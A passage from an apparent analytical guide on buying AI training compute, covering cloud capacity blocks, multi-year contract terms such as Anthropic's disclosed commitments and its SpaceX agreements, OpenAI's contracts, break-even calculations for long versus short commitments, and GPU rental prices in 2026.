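| Beam, pretraining only | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 1,024 seventh-generation TPUs for 90 days (one Google request) | 7.2 × 10²⁴ |
| 2,048 H100s for 182 days | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
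| 4,096 Trainium2 chips for 182 days | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| GPT-4, as estimated by Epoch AI | about 2 × 10²⁵ |
| 2,048 B200s for 182 days | 2.9 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 3 | more than 10²⁶ |
| The example run on 129,000 B200s | 10²⁷ |

The H100 ceiling is a little below the training compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. A lab could exceed GPT-4's compute by booking B200s, paying about $111 million in advance. Matching only GPT-4's results would take much less compute. Even at the low end of Epoch AI's range, better methods halve the compute needed each year, so three years of progress would reduce GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to about 2.5 × 10²⁴. One block of 512 H100s could supply that, if the lab had good data and knew the newer methods.

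Reflection AI's Beam is a useful test of what a well-funded smaller lab could do. On 2,048 chips of a similar speed, Beam's pretraining would take about 66 days and its main reinforcement learning campaign another 144. The lab would need about 210 days in total, so it would have to book a second set of blocks, which Amazon might not have available.

The largest models need far more compute than a booking can provide. The 54 days of Llama 3 training that Meta documented used 2.4 times as many H100-days as the H100 ceiling allows. At that ceiling's pace, even 10²⁶ FLOP, less than Grok 3 used, would take almost four years. The example run is about 80 times the H100 ceiling and 35 times the B200 ceiling.

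AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML* quotes customers including Arcee, which trains small language models, and the design company Canva. Arcee's chief executive praises getting a cluster within a couple of days. A frontier lab might use a block for an experiment, but it can't get the chips for its final training run that quickly, because a cluster of that size is available only through a negotiated contract.

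### When the size or dates aren't available

The published limits are maximums, and Amazon doesn't promise to have that many chips free. It doesn't offer 64-instance blocks for every type of chip in every region. In October 2026, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that its large allocations for 2026 had sold out and that 2027 was "largely sold out", according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Says Large AWS Capacity Blocks Are Sold Out for 2026* (2026). The "capacity blocks" in that headline appear to be large, long-term commitments rather than the product customers book online. Amazon says it reserves some capacity for customers who haven't committed in advance, but InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold out through 2027, with On-Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026) reports that some users had trouble getting even ordinary machines.

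A lab is best protected if it has several acceptable plans before it starts searching. A run designed for 512 GPUs over four weeks could use 256 GPUs over eight, for about the same price, if the lab has checked that its software works at both sizes. The lab can also look in other regions, or at other chips it has already tested. If the release date can't move, it should search as soon as the booking window opens, eight weeks before the start. A lab that is relying on finding a block next year has not yet secured any capacity for that run.

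### When two blocks are in different places

Amazon places the machines within a block close together, but it doesn't promise to place two blocks near each other. If a lab needs 1,024 GPUs and buys two blocks of 512, the blocks may be in different buildings or different cities. The link between them could be too slow for a single training run that uses both, and the lab can't return or move either block.

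Each offer names its Availability Zone, Amazon's term for a group of one or more data centres, so the lab can rule out blocks in different zones before it pays. Blocks in the same zone still may not share a fast network, so the lab should ask Amazon about that first. It is safer to plan work that doesn't require the blocks to exchange data, such as training on one and running experiments on the other, or to use them one after the other. Amazon's SageMaker HyperPod, a service for managing training jobs, can reserve several blocks and run a job across them.

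### When the run takes longer than the block

A lab that expects to train for 21 days on 512 H100s will need a little over 23 days if it loses 10% of the time to failures. Amazon sells blocks of this length only in whole weeks, so the lab has to book 28 days, and the fourth week costs about $447,000. It could instead book three weeks and extend later, but by then someone else may have taken the chips, and the price may have gone up.

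The better choice depends on how much a delay would matter. A lab with a fixed release date should probably pay for the fourth week. A lab that could wait a month for another block may prefer to take the risk, as long as it can continue from a checkpoint. Either lab should compare its actual training speed with the plan on the first day and, if the run is too slow, ask for an extension as soon as it can. It can ask from the start on a block of up to 56 days, but has to wait until day 63 on a 119-day block.

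Checkpoints protect the lab only if they are stored somewhere that remains available after the rental ends. SF Compute recommends object storage, a cloud service that keeps files separate from the rented machines. An hour on 512 H100s costs about $2,700, so a lab that saves every hour risks losing roughly that much computing when the block ends. A lab that keeps its only checkpoints on the machines' own disks could lose the whole run. Amazon sends a warning ten minutes before the shutdown starts, which may be too late to begin saving a very large model, so labs should schedule the last save from the beginning.

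### When the data arrives late

The block starts on the booked date whether or not the lab is ready. A day of idle time on 512 H100s costs about $64,000. Text datasets are fairly compact, but image and video datasets can be very large. Copying one petabyte (10¹⁵ bytes) over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes more than nine days. If the lab starts copying only when the block begins, it wastes about $590,000 on idle GPUs.

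The lab can avoid this by copying the data to storage near the block before the start date. It knows the location as soon as it sees the offer, so a block booked several weeks ahead usually leaves enough time. A block that starts in 30 minutes is useful only if the data is already there. The lab should also run its software on one or two machines of the same type beforehand, to confirm that it can read the data and save a checkpoint. On Google's cloud, it also needs to check its quotas for disks and network addresses. A calendar reservation covers the chips but not these, and the lab can't start its reserved machines without enough of them.

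## Signing a multi-year capacity contract

A lab that needs more chips than it can book online has to negotiate a contract. If the provider has to buy chips or build a site for that one customer, it will usually want a commitment of several years. The example run needs about 132,000 B200s for 125 days, which costs $1.19 billion at $3 per GPU-hour. A three-year contract for the same chips at the same price comes to about $10.4 billion. The lab would be committing almost nine times the cost of the run and would need other work for the chips during the remaining 32 months.

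Labs and providers normally keep these contracts confidential, but Anthropic had to describe its main ones because it was selling shares to the public. It did so in a Form S-1, the US filing that contains the prospectus for investors. Anthropic published the S-1 on 26 October 2026 and amended it three times, ending with *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 17 November. Its commitments were still growing during those weeks, and in the first week the minimum it owed Google rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion, Rijo reports.

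### What the provider has to deliver

A contract can define capacity as a number of chips of a certain type, an amount of power, or a sum the customer will spend. A lab that signs for 132,000 B200s knows how much computation it is getting, but it will still be paying for B200s in the third year. If hardware keeps improving 1.35-fold a year, a dollar spent on new chips after three years will buy about 2.5 times as much computation. A promise to spend a sum can leave the lab free to move to newer chips, but it doesn't guarantee how many it will get. Anthropic's minimums with its three largest cloud suppliers are sums of money, so an outsider can't convert them into chips or FLOP without guessing the price.

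Large orders usually arrive in tranches, each with its own delivery date. If the provider delivers the 132,000 chips in four equal tranches, three months apart, and charges for each from the day it arrives, the lab will have paid about $1.3 billion for the first three by the time the last one arrives. That is more than the run will cost. Until then, the lab can use the early chips for experiments or to serve customers, but it can't start the full run. A lab with no other use for the early chips should negotiate for fewer and later tranches, or for a lower fee until the cluster is complete. SpaceX agreed to a reduced fee for May and June 2026, while it was still handing over capacity to Anthropic, according to the SpaceX filing that Willison quotes.

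### Minimum payments

Most of the money in these contracts is take-or-pay, so the customer owes a minimum payment whether or not it uses the capacity. The newsletter writer Sean (2026) explains in *Take-or-Pay vs Purchase Commitment* that billing normally starts when the provider delivers. A lab that pays $3 per GPU-hour and leaves half the hours idle effectively pays $6 for each hour it uses.

Anthropic has minimums of this kind with Google, Amazon and Microsoft, and must pay them "regardless of actual usage", according to the S-1 as quoted in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). The figures below come from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The yearly averages spread each minimum evenly, but the real payments will probably start lower and rise as capacity arrives.

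| Supplier | Minimum | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion |
| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion |

Anthropic has to pay Google and Amazon the difference if it buys less than it committed to. If it bought only $100 billion of services from Google by July 2033, it would owe roughly another $21.3 billion, subject to some adjustments and exceptions.

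Anthropic has very few ways to end these commitments early. It can end any of the three agreements if the supplier commits a material breach, meaning a serious failure to do what it promised, and doesn't fix it. It can also cancel any tranche that Microsoft hasn't delivered. Anthropic would still be bound by the minimums if demand for Claude weakened or another supplier offered a lower price.

A firm minimum still depends on the customer's ability to pay. Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September, nearly twice what it expects to pay on all its commitments over the following 12 months. Its share sale then raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The near-term payments therefore look secure, but those due in the 2030s depend on revenue Anthropic has yet to earn.

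### Term and price

Longer contracts have lower prices because the provider can spread the cost of its chips and building over more years. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that customers with contracts of five years or more pay between a quarter and just under half of the short-term price per megawatt.

Providers quote prices in different forms, so a lab comparing offers should convert them all to the same unit. The June 2026 version of the SpaceX agreements set a fee of $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 GPUs (Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic and SpaceX*, 2026). Dividing by the number of chips and by the 730 hours in an average month gives about $5.27 per GPU-hour, averaged over several kinds of chip. If a contract states a total sum, the buyer can make this calculation only if the provider also commits to a price list or a number of chips.

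The lab also needs to know whether the price can change. Anthropic warned investors that if its suppliers have trouble raising money, its contracted capacity "may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered" (quoted in Cape Fear Advisors, *Anthropic, Amended*, 2026). If a contract allows repricing in such a case, the lab must either pay more or look for chips elsewhere, probably when other labs are looking too.

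### When the chips arrive late

If billing starts at delivery, a late delivery costs the provider income and delays the lab's work. In the example, all the chips have to be working by 30 April 2028 for the model to come out on 1 December. If the last tranche arrives three months late, the release slips to about the beginning of March 2029. The lab may owe nothing for the missing chips, but it is still paying for the tranches that have arrived.

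Anthropic has the right to cancel undelivered Microsoft tranches and keep the capacity that did arrive, which limits what it pays. But a lab that cancels a late tranche and orders from someone else may face another wait of 12 to 18 months, so it will often do better to keep waiting for the original order. That weakens the threat to cancel, at least while chips are scarce.

Anthropic has a harder test to meet with Google and Amazon, because it has to show a material breach and give the supplier a chance to fix it. Whether a three-month delay would qualify depends on how the contract defines a breach. A lab negotiating its own contract can ask for something more exact:

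- a date after which it may cancel a late tranche without having to prove a breach
- a reduction in the fee for tranches that have arrived but are of little use without the missing one
- a right to equivalent chips at another site
- a matching extension at the end of the term, if the lab wants one

The contract's definition of delivery matters as much as the delivery date, because it determines who pays for the weeks of testing. A lab planning a single large run should define delivery as a working cluster of a stated size that has passed an agreed test.

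### Conditions that come before the commitment

A lab and a provider can sign a contract that takes effect only if certain conditions are met, such as the provider obtaining a loan, a building or a permit. Until then, neither the capacity nor the lab's bill is certain.

Anthropic reported in its 2 November amendment that about $213.8 billion of its $895.4 billion in total commitments came from arrangements that could be terminated or that depended on conditions such as the supplier's financing, facilities or regulatory approvals. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) also gives the $213.8 billion figure.

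The conditions vary by contract. Lambda, a cloud company that mainly rents out GPUs, has to secure the lease on a facility, or $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to it ends. Nscale, a similar company, has promised its "best efforts" to obtain financing, so it has to try but hasn't guaranteed success. Anthropic's commitment to the chipmaker AMD depends on pricing, financing and capacity terms, according to Cape Fear Advisors. A planner could reasonably count on Lambda's capacity once Lambda has the lease, but should treat a deal without an agreed price as an intention to buy.

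Only about $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion is due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026. Almost all of the conditional money is therefore due after September 2027, and outsiders may not know for some time how much of that capacity will exist.

Conditions can protect the lab as well as the provider. A lab that signs before the provider has power at the site should include a condition that ends the commitment if the power isn't available by a certain date. Otherwise the lab may have to hold money in reserve for capacity that never comes, and lenders may count the commitment against it when it tries to finance replacement capacity.

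### The SpaceX agreements

Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX are much easier to end. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) put their total value at almost $45 billion, or $1.25 billion a month for three years. But after an initial three months, either company could end the agreements on 90 days' notice, according to the amended SpaceX prospectus quoted in Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*. Only about six months of payments, at most $7.5 billion, were therefore certain.

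The two companies had expanded the agreements by October. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, expected in December 2026. The total could reach $120.5 billion over terms that run into 2029. Neither side can give notice until an initial period ends, in January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other. After that, Zinner explains, either can cancel on 90 days' notice.

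Cape Fear Advisors estimates that the agreements could end in early April and at the end of May 2027 at the earliest. Six months at the full rate, from December to May, would cost $18.6 billion, but the guaranteed amount is lower because one agreement could end in April. Excluding what Anthropic pays before December, less than a sixth of the $120.5 billion is therefore certain.

SpaceX also has the right to leave, and it was the side that wanted that right. Musk wrote in May that "the short term was our request, not Anthropic's", because SpaceX might need the computing power back. According to Cape Fear Advisors, SpaceX's lawyers told the US securities regulator that the company could easily rent the capacity to other customers.

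This is a serious limit for a lab planning a final run. If the provider gave notice in the first 35 days of the 125-day example run, the lab would lose the chips before the run finished. It could save a checkpoint and continue elsewhere, but only if it had another cluster of similar size with its software already working there. Capacity on 90 days' notice is better suited to serving customers, running experiments, or training runs of less than three months. Anthropic's initial periods reduce the risk until early 2027. After that, Anthropic depends on SpaceX continuing to prefer collecting rent to taking the chips back.

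### Why the totals differ

News reports give different totals for Anthropic's commitments, mainly because they count different things. Before the public filing, KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* gave a figure from a confidential prospectus seen by Reuters. Later, AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) added up signed computing contracts across the industry, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026) gave the total at the time of the listing.

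| Total | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $276.2 billion | Minimums with Google, Amazon and Microsoft | Sean |
| $389.9 billion | The same three suppliers plus SpaceX, from the October filing | Kahn |
| At least $475 billion | Cloud computing purchases from major partners | Kahn |
| At least $518 billion | Six partners, over a decade | KSL |
| $671.5 billion | Signed computing contracts at face value, without data centre leases | AIStockWire |
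| Up to $750 billion | Cloud purchases plus leases of chips | Kahn |
| $900.9 billion | All purchase and lease commitments, including leases that haven't started | EconoTimes |

Kahn describes the total as "at least" $389.9 billion, but that is exactly the sum of the three minimums in the October filing, which come to $269.4 billion, and the $120.5 billion maximum for SpaceX. Because it mixes minimums with a maximum, the total is neither the least nor the most Anthropic could pay.

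Totals across several companies can also count some money twice. A cloud company may lease a data centre and then rent the computing to a lab, so a total may include both the lease and the lab's contract. AIStockWire keeps data centre leases in a separate list for this reason.

### Sorting Anthropic's $900.9 billion

The $900.9 billion figure dates from the 10 November amendment. Anthropic's disclosures allow only a partial breakdown of it by type of commitment, because the types overlap.

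| Kind of commitment | Amount | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Minimums with Google, Amazon and Microsoft | $276.2 billion | Supplier's uncured breach, or undelivered Microsoft tranches |
| Leases signed but not started by 30 September | $451.2 billion, estimated | Termination rights or unmet conditions in some leases |
| Conditional or terminable arrangements | $213.8 billion, from the 2 November amendment | Termination, or failure to get financing, facilities or approvals |
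| SpaceX agreements | Up to $120.5 billion | 90 days' notice from either side after early 2027 |
| Additional TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031 | $125–150 billion, estimated | Smaller deliveries, lower prices or unmet deployment conditions |

The first three rows add up to $941.2 billion, which is more than the total. Some of the leases that haven't started are also conditional, so they belong in two rows. Anthropic leaves the TPU estimate out of its table of contractual obligations. It is also unclear how much of the SpaceX maximum the $900.9 billion includes.

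We can still set rough limits on the firm part. The lower limit is the $276.2 billion in minimums, less whatever Anthropic has paid towards them since April. The upper limit is about $682 billion, which is the $895.4 billion total minus the $213.8 billion from the same date. AIStockWire marks $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancellable, which falls between the two limits. But that figure leaves out data centre leases and includes other contracts at face value, so it doesn't establish how much is firm.

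According to EconoTimes, Anthropic expects $70.7 billion of the $900.9 billion total to fall due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026, and $451.6 billion in all before the end of 2030. About half of the total falls due between 2031 and 2045. A forecaster who compares the full amount with one year of Anthropic's revenue, or treats it as money for chips this decade, will overstate how fast Anthropic's capacity is about to grow.

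Some of Anthropic's future capacity will not appear in the total. For instance, a lease under Anthropic Direct can cover space for accelerators that Anthropic hasn't yet ordered. The total can therefore overstate what Anthropic must pay under its present contracts and also omit part of what it will eventually spend.

### OpenAI's contracts

OpenAI has not published a comparable filing, so outsiders have to piece together its commitments from its announcements and its suppliers' accounts. AIStockWire counts $730.4 billion in signed contracts.

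| Supplier | Face value | Public cancellation terms |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | About $300 billion | None |
| Microsoft | $250 billion | None |
| Amazon | About $138 billion | None |
| CoreWeave and Cerebras | $42.4 billion together | Partly cancellable |

The Amazon figure is AIStockWire's $248 billion total for both labs minus Anthropic's $110 billion. Cerebras makes its own AI chips and sells computing on them.

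The documents behind $688 billion of these contracts, or 94% of the total, don't show whether OpenAI can cancel. OpenAI's contracts may have minimums as strict as Anthropic's, or they may be as easy to exit as the SpaceX agreements. The two labs' totals are similar in size, but outsiders can judge only how binding Anthropic's is.

OpenAI describes its progress mainly in gigawatts. In January 2025 it set a goal of securing 10 gigawatts of capacity in the United States by 2029. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) reports that by the end of April 2026 the company had passed that goal and had added more than 3 gigawatts in the previous 90 days.

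Capacity that a lab has "secured" is not necessarily running. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had only 1.9 gigawatts in use at the end of 2025. It could not have built and filled another 3 gigawatts of data centres in 90 days, so most of the 10 gigawatts it had secured must not have been available yet.

It is also uncertain how much computing the 10 gigawatts would provide. If the figure means IT power and every site used Nvidia's GB200s, the total would be about 12 million H100-equivalents, roughly seven times OpenAI's compute stock at the end of 2025. If it means facility power, and the sites need as much extra power for cooling and losses as the Ohio site, the same calculation gives 9.6 million. Newer chips would raise both numbers. OpenAI also hasn't published which contracts supply which part of the 10 gigawatts, so the capacity can't be matched to dollar amounts.

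The supplier's finances also matter when so much capacity has yet to arrive. Oracle announced in November that its OpenAI contract was fully funded after it raised $20 billion (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). If so, this removes one reason for delay but doesn't affect whether OpenAI can cancel. In *Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculated the ratio of suppliers' commitments to their yearly revenue as 9.9 for Oracle and 3,133 for Nscale, a smaller supplier. A young company with a large first customer can have a ratio like Nscale's, but its past business then offers almost no evidence that it can deliver.

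### Questions to ask of an announced deal

A press release rarely answers all of these questions, but the supplier's next quarterly report or a prospectus from either company often answers a few more.

- Is the figure a minimum, a maximum or an estimate? Look for "at least", "up to" and "expected" in the original document, because headlines often drop them.
- How much falls due in the next 12 months, and how much after 2030?
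- When can each side first leave, and what would the customer have paid by then? If the answer is six months' fees, treat the deal as a six-month deal that may continue.
- What does the supplier still need before the contract takes effect? A missing permit or loan is a reason to give the capacity less than full weight in a forecast.
- Does the contract promise a number of chips, or only power or spending? If it is power, find out whether the figure includes cooling.
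- When does each tranche arrive, and what counts as delivery?
- What can the customer do about a late tranche, other than wait or cancel?
- Is the capacity new? An announcement may extend an earlier deal, or describe a site that another company has already announced.
- Which version of the contract does the figure come from? The monthly fee in the SpaceX agreements more than doubled between June and October 2026, and the first date for giving notice moved from about August to the following January.

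## Choosing between short and long commitments

A lab that signs early for several years usually gets a lower price and is more certain to have chips, but it must pay for them even when it has no use for them. If it waits, it pays only for what it needs, but at a higher price, and it may find no chips available. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), the big AI labs dominate four- and five-year contracts, often for 24,000 to 48,000 or more Nvidia GB300 chips. Smaller labs mostly sign for one to three years, and rentals of under three months often use leftover capacity.

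### The break-even point

A long contract costs its hourly price times every hour in the term, whatever the lab does with the chips. Renting only when needed costs the higher short-term price, but only for the hours the lab uses. The long contract is therefore cheaper when:

**share of time used > long-term price ÷ short-term price**

If a GPU-hour costs $4 on a long contract and $7 on a short one, the long contract is cheaper for a lab that uses the chips more than 57% of the time (4 ÷ 7). Each useful hour on the long contract effectively costs $5 at 80% use and $10 at 40% use, compared with $7 on the short one.

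An hour counts as used only if the lab would have paid $7 for it. Jobs that a lab runs just because the chips are idle have some value, but usually less than $7 an hour. To justify a three-year contract at these prices, a lab with the 125-day example run needs about 500 more days of work that it would otherwise rent chips for.

A lab can mix long and short commitments. Suppose it needs 10,000 chips all year, another 10,000 for eight months and another 10,000 for four months. It would use the second group 67% of the year and the third group 33%. It should therefore take 20,000 chips on the long contract and rent the other 10,000 for only four months, which would cost $905 million a year. Taking all 30,000 on the long contract would cost $1.05 billion, and taking only 10,000 on it and renting the rest as needed would cost $964 million.

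Subletting idle chips lowers the break-even point, from 57% to 40% if the lab can get $2 for each idle hour. Some AI companies are already trying this, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*. One seller is a well-known startup that earns tens of millions of dollars a month (Faisal, 2026, *Some AI Startups Rented Too Much GPU Power*). As with resold blocks, a lab can't count on this income when demand falls.

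### If prices change during the contract

The calculation above assumes that the short-term price stays at $7. If it changes, the lab should use the average short-term price over the contract term. The table shows this calculation for a three-year contract at $4, assuming the lab uses the chips evenly and the short-term price changes once a year.

| Yearly change in the short-term price | Short-term price in year three | Break-even use |
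|---|---|---|
| Rises 20% | $10.08 | 47% |
| No change | $7.00 | 57% |
| Falls 26% | $3.84 | 75% |
| Falls 40% | $2.52 | 87% |
| Falls 50% | $1.75 | 98% |

If the price falls by more than about 52% a year, the long contract costs more even if the chips are never idle. The 26% row is the case where the rent on an old chip falls just fast enough to match the improvement in new ones, about 1.35-fold a year.

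Rents for older chips don't always fall, though. SemiAnalysis found that by early 2026, some customers were renewing H100 contracts at the price they had agreed two or three years earlier. Before late 2025, most people in the industry had expected H100 rents to drop sharply once Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200, became common.

A fall in prices does much more harm to labs that have already signed a long contract than to labs that are about to sign one. If short-term and long-term prices both drop by a third, the break-even point for a new contract is still 57%. A lab that expects prices to fall may therefore do best to rent for a few months and then sign a long contract, provided it can find chips in the meantime.

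### If there are no chips to rent

In early 2026 many labs could not have found GPUs to rent on short commitments. SemiAnalysis reported that on-demand capacity (chips rented by the hour, without a commitment) had sold out for every type of GPU. Half the providers it asked had no H100s or H200s left, even for a customer that wanted only 64. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September.

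A planner can account for this risk by estimating the revenue a lab loses when it can't get chips. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned about $1.72 in revenue for each dollar it spent on compute. At that rate, $7 of compute brings in about $12. If a lab that waits has a one-in-five chance of finding no chips, each hour it needs costs an average of $8 (0.8 × $7 + 0.2 × $12), which lowers the break-even point from 57% to 50%.

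The $12 is a rough figure, because it is revenue rather than profit and because Anthropic also uses compute for training, which earns nothing straight away. A shortage of chips for a final training run delays the model, so having the chips matters more than the break-even calculation.

### Anthropic's $5.0 billion of short-term compute

Anthropic had to buy a lot of capacity late. In the third quarter of 2026, it took delivery of $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, equal to about half of its $9.9 billion compute and infrastructure expense. According to its amended filing, quoted by Cape Fear Advisors, this capacity cost "significantly more than comparable compute" under multi-year contracts.

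Anthropic's compute expense rose 77% from the previous quarter, while revenue rose 47% to $17.0 billion. Compute therefore grew from 48% to 58% of revenue. Adjusted operating margin fell from 19% to 15%, which the company attributes primarily to the short-term compute. Its reported operating loss of $567 million is a less useful measure of the effect because it includes $2.0 billion of charges for matching donations.

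Anthropic hasn't published the size of the premium. If it was 25%, the same capacity on long contracts would have cost $4.0 billion, saving $1.0 billion, or about 6% of the quarter's revenue. At 75%, as in the $4 and $7 example, the saving would have been about $2.1 billion, or 13%.

Anthropic's choice may still have been reasonable. With its usual lead time, it would have had to order chips for the summer of 2026 during 2025. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 86 times that of the fourth quarter of 2024, and ordering in advance for that much growth would have been a huge risk. By the summer, the alternative to expensive chips was probably to turn customers away or cut back on research. Compute expense rose by $4.3 billion over the quarter and revenue by $5.4 billion, so the extra capacity may well have paid for itself, though outsiders can't tell how much of the new revenue depended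 on it.

Much of this capacity probably came from SpaceX. SpaceX earned $5.03 billion in the same quarter from one unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors notes the match, but neither company connects the two amounts in its filing.

### Securing the building first and the chips later

Through its leasing programme, Anthropic Direct, Anthropic secures buildings and power early but delays committing to accelerators "until our specific compute needs are more certain", according to the filing. As the dedicated sites open, it plans to replace its expensive short-term rentals with cheaper long-term capacity.

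It makes sense to commit to buildings and power before chips, because they usually take longer to obtain and stay useful longer. Some of Anthropic's power deals run for 20 years, four times as long as its chip leases, according to Global Data Center Hub. A site with power can house several generations of chips, while a lab that orders chips two years early has to use the ones it chose then.

Most of the money at risk is also in the hardware. Akash Network, a marketplace for rented computing, cites an estimate that a 17% price rise would add at least $5 billion to the hardware cost of a one-gigawatt data centre. That implies the hardware costs about $29 billion per gigawatt. If Anthropic waits a year to choose the chips for such a site, and hardware improves at its usual rate, it can buy 35% more computing power for the same money.

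Waiting can also make the chips more expensive. The 17% in that estimate was a reported increase in the price of Nvidia systems shipping from early 2027. A rise of that size on top of the usual trend would reduce the 35% gain from waiting to about 15%. Other customers may also have already ordered the chips the lab wants, leaving it paying for an empty building.

A phased commitment can still be large. Forlini reports that Anthropic's rent under its five-year leases totals $125.2 billion before interest. Once Anthropic has committed to the chips, it has the same risk of idle hardware as any other lab with a long contract, and it may still owe money for power long after the chips are obsolete. Phasing lets Anthropic make the most expensive decision last, when it has the best information about demand.

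### Rental prices in 2026

The price of a one-year H100 contract rose almost 40%, from $1.70 per GPU-hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise mainly to demand for coding agents, image and video generation, and open models. Memory also became much more expensive, which raised the price of new servers and led some cloud companies to delay or abandon planned clusters.

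The rise continued into the autumn. The table compares Akash Network's median on-demand prices for August with prices in late November. The H200 figure comes from Parekh (2026), in *AI*, and the other two come from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

| Chip | August 2026 | Late November 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | $4.47 | $6.53 | +46% |
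| B200 | $6.22 | $9.52 | +53% |
| B300 | $7.98 | $10.85 | +36% |

The two columns come from different sources, so the changes are approximate. Parekh separately says the B200's rent has risen 48% since late August, which is close to the change in the table.

But by late November, prices were already below their peaks. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply". Rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen 30–40% within weeks, according to a Chinese summary of that report, 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026). The chief executive of Featherless AI had leased B200s and B300s for three to five years at 20% below the average October price.

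SpaceX cut its price for small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 per GPU-hour to between $10 and $12, roughly what its largest customers already paid, so the cut removed the premium that smaller customers had been paying for scarce chips.

SemiAnalysis later measured a 10% fall in contract prices for the B300 and GB300 in November, the first monthly fall on record for most of the contracts it follows. It attributes the fall to new supply rather than weak demand, according to 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026). For most of 2026, the big labs and cloud companies had tied up almost all new capacity in five-year contracts, so few chips were available for shorter terms and the few deals that did take place gave a distorted price. Three sources of supply are now changing that:

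- Nvidia is working with several smaller cloud companies to bring more than 600 megawatts online, mostly for contracts of one to three years. That is enough for about 290,000 GB300s.
- SpaceX is building 3 gigawatts and plans to offer capacity on short terms.
- New US export rules have left about 300 megawatts, previously rented to overseas customers, looking for tenants.

A buyer can now reserve 20,000 GB300s starting in February 2027. Waiting is therefore much less risky for a mid-sized lab than it was in the spring.

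The largest labs may not benefit yet. Elon Musk responded to the figures by saying that rents are still rising steeply for large clusters with fast networks, and falling mainly for clusters of under 5,000 GPUs with slower networks. Musk has an interest in saying so, because SpaceX rents out large clusters. But SpaceX also wants to rent GB300s that are already running and use them to serve its Grok models, so that it can devote all the Colossus 2 capacity it hasn't rented out to training.

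### Anthropic's 50,000 H200s

According to 自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026), SemiAnalysis also told institutional clients in a report in the week of 24 November that Anthropic would not renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s from SpaceX. The public knows the details only from press accounts, which differ on how definite the decision is. 钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下調Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* presents it as settled, while a Benzinga headline says only that Anthropic "may not renew".

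Anthropic is letting its lease on the chips run out, not breaking it, although some accounts describe this as handing the chips back. SpaceX is offering the chips to new tenants from early 2027 at about $5 per GPU-hour, 23% below the market price of $6.53. Such a low price for a cluster this large seems to conflict with Musk's claim that large clusters are still getting more expensive, although the H200 is an older chip and SpaceX may have set a low price to avoid a gap between tenants.

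The decision is weak evidence that Anthropic needs less computing power. At $5 an hour each, 50,000 chips cost about $183 million a month, or roughly 6% of the $3.1 billion a month that Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX once it has all its contracted capacity. Anthropic had already said it planned to replace short-term compute as long-term capacity arrived. Cape Fear Advisors had predicted in early November that Anthropic would drop SpaceX's capacity first, since it was expensive and either side could soon end the agreements on 90 days' notice.

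### Why price indexes disagree

In November, measures of GPU rents moved by very different amounts, and some moved in opposite directions. Ornn, a rental platform, bases its index on completed rentals.

| Measure | What it covers | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | Negotiated contracts | B300 and GB300 down 10% in November |
| Ornn | Completed on-demand rentals | B200 down 8.8% from 8 to 24 November |
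| EconoTimes | An "implied" rental price | B200 up 4.7% in the week to 28 November |
| The Information | Multi-year contracts for some advanced chips | Down 30–40% within weeks |

Part of the disagreement is about dates. The B200's price could have fallen until 24 November and recovered a little by the 28th, in which case Ornn and EconoTimes are both right.

The price of renting a chip depends on the length of the rental. The hourly price reflects how scarce chips are today, while a five-year price reflects how scarce both sides expect them to be over the five years. When a large amount of new supply is due in 2027, the five-year price can fall sharply while the hourly price barely moves.

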